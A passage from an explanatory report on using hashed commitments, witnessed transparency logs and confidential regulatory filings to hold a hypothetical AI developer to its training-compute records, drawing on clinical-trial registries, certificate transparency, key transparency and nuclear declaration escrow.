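A trial's outcomes are what it measures, such as patients' blood pressure after 12 weeks, and the primary outcome is the one the researchers planned to judge the treatment by. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success. Public registers were meant to prevent this, which is the same trick as swapping commitments.

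*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the trial's original plan, or with its register entry if no plan was available. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 undeclared outcomes, more than five per trial on average. The guidelines that the journals were listed as endorsing allow such changes if the article declares them.

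Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with undeclared discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. An editor at one of the two wrote that inaccurate register entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registers. The other journal replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

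One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, two in separate public registers and one in the trial's protocol. Even if all three documents had reliable dates and valid hashes, the researchers could still have chosen among them later. A rule naming in advance the one register that counts would have prevented this.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, studied registers that keep every old version of an entry, much as a transparency log would. Of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres, 23% had changed a primary outcome in the register after the trial began. In a random sample of 292, the researchers also read the published articles:

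- In 161 trials (55%), a primary outcome had changed at some point, including between the register and the article.
- In 41 of these, the article matched the latest entry, so only someone who read the older versions would have noticed the change.
- Only two of the 161 articles mentioned a change.

Many of the changes were harmless, such as a more precise description of a measurement. Holst and colleagues classified the changes in 67 trials as major, for example because a primary outcome had disappeared, but only 13 of the 41 hidden cases were major. The reviewers also often disagreed at first about whether an article matched its register entry. Other studies vary in how often they find changes and how often researchers admit them. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites rates of 18% and 31% for changed primary outcomes. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome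 reporting in COVID-19 publications*, 19 of 87 register entries had changed, and the publications justified 8 of them.

These registers seem to have preserved the evidence, but editors and reviewers did not read it. An append-only log of hashes could fail in the same way. Arden's second commitment, for example, could go unnoticed in the log for years if everyone looked only at the latest one. Anyone who relies on a record should therefore also receive a list of all its earlier versions and an explanation for each change.

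Many corrections are not necessarily a bad sign, however. Industry-sponsored trials changed their register entries more often than others (47% against 14%), and Holst and colleagues suggest this could reflect better reporting. Similarly, a developer with four logged corrections may be more careful than one with none.

Hashes would make it much easier to check whether an opened record matches its commitment, because software can do this in less than a second and nobody has to argue about the wording. But if Arden opens two versions with different compute totals, an expert still has to work out why they differ. A hash also fixes a vague sentence as firmly as a precise one. If the March record says only that Arden counted "training compute", Arden can decide in November whether that included the first stage, so the record should specify how Arden counted.

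### Results that never arrive

Some registered trials report their results late or never. The 2007 US law provides for fines, but Turner and colleagues describe enforcement as lax, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. They also note that many journals that claim to require advance registration still publish trials registered late or not at all.

When a trial's results are overdue, its public entry still describes the trial, so patients and other researchers know what is missing and can ask for it. If Arden never opens its commitment, outsiders can't tell whether it covers a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations or a blank page, and they may have no right to find out. The uncollected fines also suggest that a regulator's power to demand the record achieves little if nobody uses it.

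## Publishing the hash and filing the record in confidence

A developer can put its commitment in a public log and file the record itself with a regulator. Everyone then sees the same date and the same number of commitments, while the regulator can read the record and punish the developer if it is false. But even a salted hash lets rivals see who committed, when, and how often, and most ways of hiding this weaken some part of the log's protection.

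### One entry, two regulators

Suppose the European Commission and New York's new AI office both agree to accept such filings from developers below their thresholds, although their current rules don't provide for it. The procedure could be:

1. Before training starts, Arden and the two regulators agree on one log, one account and one list of witnesses.
2. On 9 March Arden salts and hashes its record, puts the commitment in a small numbered file and logs that file. It gets back an inclusion proof for entry 5,017 and a countersigned checkpoint.
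3. Arden sends the Commission the record, the salt, the small file and the log proof, with a signed statement that the record is complete.
4. The Commission recomputes the commitment, checks the proof and confirms that its own monitor found the same entry. Its receipt names entry 5,017.
5. Arden sends New York an identical package, and New York repeats the checks against the same entry.
6. The bank gets the small file and the log proof, but neither the record nor the salt. It asks the Commission whether it has opened entry 5,017 and found a matching record.

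The entry number lets the Commission answer the bank without describing the record. Arden should consent to this answer in advance, since confidentiality law might otherwise prevent it.

Because the salt is on file, Arden cannot later claim to have lost it. If the Commission loses the file, as the SEC lost its chair's messages, Arden can replace it only with the same record, because no other would match entry 5,017. However, a break-in at the regulator would expose the record, so a cautious developer that has committed to each field separately could file only the fields the regulator needs.

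### Who would now have to help Arden

Suppose Arden writes a new record in November and persuades an official to put it among the March filings. This could work if the confidential filing were the only safeguard. With the hash also published, the new record needs a matching hash in the log, but entry 5,017 already holds the old record's hash. The log's operator cannot fix this alone, because both regulators have a March checkpoint on file with the witnesses' signatures. To backdate the record for everyone, Arden would need help from the operator, the required number of witnesses and an official at each regulator.

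Swapping is also harder. If Arden logs two rival commitments in March and files only one record, the Commission's monitor would find both entries. A corrupt official could ignore the second, but New York's monitor would find it too.

Arden can also no longer give the two regulators different records. A record with 9.2 × 10^24 operations and one with 1.1 × 10^25 cannot both match entry 5,017. The log operator could show each regulator a different tree, but the regulators would notice as soon as they compared checkpoints, and honest witnesses would have refused to sign the second tree.

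Some collusion is still possible. If the Commission is the only authority that opens the record, one corrupt official can tell the bank that the record matches when Arden has filed only a blank page. Nobody can disprove this from the log, which contains only a hash, but a second regulator could by opening the record, as could an auditor whom Arden allows to see it. The operator and enough witnesses could also show the bank a different tree from the one they show everyone else. The bank would detect this by comparing its checkpoint with the Commission's.

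### What rivals can learn from an entry

People can learn a lot from certificate log entries that nobody thought were sensitive. Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, searched the domain names in almost all known website certificates. They found that in October 2017 the television company Discovery had obtained a certificate for an internal address containing "samsungtv", eight months before it released its app for Samsung televisions. Other certificates revealed more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service. An IBM database service had put its users' email addresses into its domain names, which exposed 5,861 addresses, almost half of them belonging to IBM staff.

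Arden's entries would reveal less, because the model's name is in the small file, which Arden keeps. But by default, signing with Sigstore publishes the email address behind the account, even if the user has hidden it on GitHub. In Sigstore's demonstration, a single command found more than a hundred entries for one developer's address. *Speranza* (2023), a proposal for more private software signing, notes that complaints about this have held back Sigstore's adoption. Arden can use a company address instead of an employee's, but rivals would still recognise the company.

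The timing of entries is harder to hide. Roberts and Levin charted the growth of seven websites from the dates on which each new user's certificate first appeared. Now suppose Arden logs a hash every day of a 90-day training run, and a rival has heard that Arden's cluster has 1,200 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations a second. The rival multiplies:

1,200 × 90 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 9.3 × 10^24

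This is an upper limit because chips rarely run at full speed for months, but it is very close to the figure Arden used a salt to hide.

### Staying out of the log

Some organisations have responded by avoiding public logs. According to *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), the certificate authority Symantec used to run a log, Deneb, to hide the names of its customers' internal servers. A company can also set up a private certificate authority and install it on its employees' computers, so that their browsers don't require evidence of logging. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) warns that an attacker who takes over this authority may be able to read all the employees' traffic. Roberts and Levin describe the paper's alternative as logging the domain's owner and a commitment to the rest of the name. They think this would have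 hidden most of the leaks they found, but not those from timing.

GitHub, where many companies keep their source code, can produce a signed statement, or attestation, about where and how a piece of software was built. GitHub records attestations for public projects in Sigstore's public log. For private projects, it uses its own Sigstore installation, which "does not have a transparency log", according to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*. The launch announcement, *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024), had described a private log for these projects.

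A customer can still verify a private attestation but cannot use a public log to check how many others exist. The signer also loses the warning that a monitor of the public log would give if someone else misused its account. If Arden signed its training record privately, it could sign a conflicting record the next day, with an equally valid signature and no public trace.

An attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, shows why a missing entry can be useful evidence. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases in December 2024 came through the project's normal release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later ones with a leaked access token, and these had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two groups apart. A regulator can likewise treat an unlogged training record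 as suspect, but only if it requires developers to log every record.

### Many commitments under one root

Arden can reveal less by logging less often. It could collect a month's commitments in a Merkle tree of its own and log only the root, so that rivals would see twelve entries a year. To open a commitment, Arden would hand over the usual files and a proof that connects the commitment to that month's root. For a batch of 1,000 commitments, the proof adds ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

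If Arden makes a commitment on 2 March but includes it in the 31 March root, the log proves only that the commitment existed by 31 March. Arden can prove the earlier date with a private timestamp token from 2 March.

An auditor or trade association could also combine commitments from many developers, so that rivals couldn't tell whether Arden's was among them. The intermediary would know which developers had committed and might leak that information. It could also leave out Arden's commitment, but Arden would notice when its proof didn't arrive.

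Swapping is a more serious problem, because Arden can put two rival commitments under the same root, and outsiders will see only one entry. Even a regulator that knows about the batch can't tell from the root how many commitments are under it. The best solution comes from nuclear disarmament.

### A nuclear declaration that a state opens in steps

In disarmament talks, the United States has wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons at the start. North Korea has good reason to refuse, since the declaration would be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the full declaration at once and reveal it site by site.

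They divide the map into a grid with a spacing of one minute of latitude and longitude, which gives

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

Each point has its own leaf in a Merkle tree. The leaf contains a commitment to the details of the site there, or to the fact that there is no site. Only 100 to 200 real sites are expected, but outsiders can't tell their leaves from the empty ones. North Korea publishes only the root. When it is ready to allow an inspection, it opens one leaf and proves that the leaf belongs to the tree, without revealing anything about the other points.

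A leaf can also have layers. The outer layer gives the site's type, location and status, and contains the hash of an inner layer that lists warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer months before the inner one. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which sets an earliest date for the commitment, as a beacon value does.

The empty leaves help to catch omissions, which makes leaving out a site risky from the beginning. If US intelligence suspects an undeclared site, the United States names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the leaf for that location. If the leaf lists a site, inspectors can visit it later. If the leaf is empty, North Korea has to allow a special inspection.

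The regulator could assign each model one leaf in Arden's monthly batch. A valid proof would have to lead to that leaf, which holds only one commitment, so Arden could no longer hide a conflicting record elsewhere in the batch. A correction would go into the same leaf of the next month's tree.

The grid could help even more in detecting the missing training stage. Suppose Arden has ten computing clusters and commits each year to a tree of 520 leaves, one for each cluster in each week, including idle weeks. The missing stage took 21,000 chip-days, or two and a half weeks on a cluster of 1,200 chips. If an electricity bill suggests that the fourth cluster was busy in the sixth week, the regulator can demand that single leaf. Arden must then reveal the work or produce a leaf containing a specific false statement that it made before anyone asked.

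Arden could still use a cluster that isn't in the grid, for example by renting one through a subsidiary. A country's map has fixed borders, and satellites can watch suspicious places on it, but a regulator would need cloud companies' customer records to know whether its list of clusters was complete.

### Entries on a fixed schedule

Arden can also hide the timing by logging an entry every Monday at noon. When it has nothing to commit to, it hashes an empty file with a new salt. Rivals see 52 entries a year and cannot tell which stand for empty files. If Arden also wants to log daily hashes during training, it has to log them every day of the year.

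A real commitment may wait up to a week for its slot, and the schedule has to continue through holidays, office moves and server failures. If Arden started it a week before training and stopped it a week after, or skipped a Monday whenever the engineers were busy with a launch, rivals would learn a lot from the gaps. Arden should therefore automate the submissions.

The empty entries give Arden 52 chances a year to hide a rival record. In November it could present one of them as the real commitment and claim the original was a dummy. The regulator should require Arden to file the contents and salt of every entry immediately, including the empty ones. Software can check a year's entries in well under a second.

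*Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes the same remedy for messaging services, which don't want competitors to know how many users they have. The operator fills its directory with fake entries at the start and then adds more, so that the directory seems to grow at a constant rate. At that scale, the fake entries take up so much space that the operator needs a way to delete old data, but Arden's 52 small entries a year would take up almost none.

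### A private log with public checkpoints

If only the log's checkpoints are public, the entries can stay private. Suppose an industry body runs a log for 30 developers, lets regulators read it and publishes one checkpoint every evening. Outsiders then cannot tell which developers made commitments that day.

The operator could still prepare two checkpoints for the same evening and give one to the regulator and the other to the bank. *Global Consistency for AKD*, by Cutter and Hurst, suggests a way to prevent this for AKD, the directory that WhatsApp uses for its users' encryption keys. The operator puts the root of each new version into a public log with witnesses, and the 17th root must be the 17th entry. A user's phone checks the root's signature, its position in the log and the witnesses' countersignatures. As in the nuclear grid, each item has one fixed position, so the operator has no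 place for a second version of the 17th root.

Someone with access still has to read the entries in a private log. Sigstore warns organisations that a private instance takes a lot of work to run and isn't watched by the public log's monitors. The regulators can count Arden's commitments in a private log, but the bank can do so only if the operator gives it access.

### Key transparency, or looking up one name in private

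Key transparency would let the bank check Arden's entries without seeing anyone else's. An encrypted messaging service has a directory of its users' public keys, and the service's operator could add a false key, as with Valsorda's keyserver. With key transparency, the service keeps the directory in a structure that outsiders can audit, but lets users look up only the people they are allowed to contact.

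A registry of training commitments could work in the same way:

1. Arden stores its commitment under the name of its model. The registry disguises the name with a verifiable random function, as that keyserver does with email addresses.
2. Arden gives the bank permission to look up that name.
3. The bank gets the latest commitment, its version number and a proof that the registry has no later version.
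4. If the version number is 3, the bank knows that there are two earlier commitments and can ask Arden why they changed.

An outside auditor checks each new version of the whole directory and signs its root. The auditor learns how many changes there were, in what order and roughly when. But it can't read names or contents, and it can't tell a new entry from an update or a real change from a fake one. McMillion acknowledges that users have to trust the auditor not to collude with the operator. If a service uses several auditors, a majority must sign.

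WhatsApp already does this at a far larger scale than a training registry would need. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, 2025) describes how the internet company Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's directory. Cloudflare confirms that every version is unique, correctly numbered and follows correctly from the previous one, without seeing names, phone numbers or keys. WhatsApp was supposed to publish a new version every 30 seconds. When publication failed, a backlog built up and the proofs grew to six times their usual size, more than Cloudflare had planned for. The paper reports no corruption on either side so far. A training registry could publish once a day, which would leave plenty of time to recover from such failures.

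The technique also helps with laws that require deletion. The registry can delete the record and salt while leaving the commitment in the tree, and nobody can then recover the contents from the commitment. The Commission could comply with its own deletion duty in the same way. But if it deleted its copy in 2031, a court in 2037 would again depend on Arden's copy, although Arden could no longer alter it without detection.

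The IETF has not finished its standard for key transparency. McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, published a new draft in November.

### Naming the developer later

Arden could also log its commitments without its name and identify itself later. It would sign them with an ordinary key, which looks like a random number, and tell the regulator in confidence that the key is Arden's. When the model comes out, or after two years, Arden would announce that the key is its own, and anyone could then find and count the old entries.

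Sigsum's log suits this well because the signer has to show the operator only a public key and a 32-byte value, which should be a hash (Sigsum, 2022). To keep out junk, however, the log accepted a key only if the key's hash appeared in the public records of an internet domain, so Arden would need a domain that nobody associates with it.

Arden has to register the key with the regulator before the first entry. Otherwise it could prepare ten keys with ten different records and later claim whichever was most convenient. It should also use a separate key for each model, so that announcing one model doesn't expose the others. It has to guard these keys for years, which Sigstore's ten-minute certificates were meant to make unnecessary.

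Rivals could still guess without much difficulty that an unknown key belongs to Arden if it appears in the log every day from December to early March and Arden launches a model in April. Delayed naming therefore works best with a fixed schedule. The bank would need to learn the key in confidence to count the entries before the announcement.

### The regulator as a witness

If entries are hidden from the public, fewer people can notice a split view. The regulator can partly compensate by acting as a witness, so that everyone who requires its signature gets a tree it has countersigned.

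With enough such witnesses, Arden could run a private log itself, and rivals would not know that it existed. The Commission, New York and the bank's auditor could all countersign each checkpoint, and nobody would accept one without all three signatures. By the earlier counting rule, Arden could then show two versions of the log only if all three colluded with it.

Any of the three could also stop the log by refusing to sign or by letting its server fail. Because a witness doesn't look at the entries, the regulators would have to download and count them separately. An official who controlled both the regulator's files and its witness key could do more damage than one who controlled only the files, so different departments should hold them.

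A completely private log would also prevent the public, including people whose writing may be in Arden's training data, from checking that Arden had committed to anything.

### SCITT, a common format for receipts

If Arden files with several regulators, it would help if they all accepted the same kind of proof. In June 2026 the IETF published a suitable standard for signed statements about products, known as SCITT, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It was written with software in mind, but it works for other products too. It is a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels of standard.

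Under SCITT, Arden signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs a log. The service checks who sent the statement, verifies the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can check offline. If the content is secret or very large, Arden can sign its hash instead.

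Two features would help against swapping. Each statement names its issuer and its subject, so if Arden always uses the same subject for a model, a regulator can collect all the statements about it. The service must also log its own admission rules, so a rule such as "one account per developer" would have a public date and history.

Birkholz and colleagues say a service equivocates when it gives out conflicting proofs about which statement is at a given position. They forbid this but let each service choose how to prevent it, for example with trusted hardware, agreement among several servers or cryptographic evidence. A receipt must contain an inclusion proof, but a consistency proof is optional. The bank therefore can't tell from a receipt alone that the Commission sees the same log, and the regulators would have to require witnesses as well. Arden can also register the same statement with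 several services and attach all the receipts, so that anyone presenting a false version would need every service to cooperate.

The provision on stolen keys is riskier. If someone steals a service's receipt-signing key, the provision lets the service roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. This is reasonable for an honest service, but a dishonest one could report a theft to drop Arden's second commitment. The regulators should keep every receipt and checkpoint they have seen, so they can show what the service removed.

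The standard does not require anyone to take part. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. They advise that readers should reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. Someone who cannot see the entries' contents may still be able to work out when a company built, signed and uploaded its products by comparing the log with other databases. A developer that uses SCITT therefore still has to choose among the remedies above.

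### The placements compared

The table shows what Arden needs for each attack and what rivals learn if everyone follows the rules. It assumes that monitors count the entries in each log and that the two regulators in the last row check the same entry. Arden can commit to a false record under any of these arrangements.

| Placement | Backdating | Swapping | Split view | What outsiders learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
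| Own website | No help, unless outsiders saved copies | No help, unless outsiders saved copies | No help | Number of hashes and claimed dates |
| Timestamp authority | The authority or its stolen key | No help, because there is no list of tokens | No help, because Arden can show each party a different token | Nothing |
| Single log | The operator and any separate timestamp authority; old checkpoints can expose it | Monitors see every entry under the agreed account | The operator | Account name, time and number of entries |
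| Witnessed log | The operator and the required number of witnesses | Monitors see every entry under the agreed account | The operator and enough witnesses | Account name, time and number of entries |
| Confidential filing | An official | The regulator sees every version, but the bank does not | No help, if two regulators never compare records | Normally nothing |
| Witnessed log and confidential filing | The operator, the required witnesses and an official at each regulator | Both regulators see every version, and the public can count them | The operator and enough witnesses, as long as nobody compares checkpoints | Account name, time and number of entries, unless Arden uses one of the remedies |
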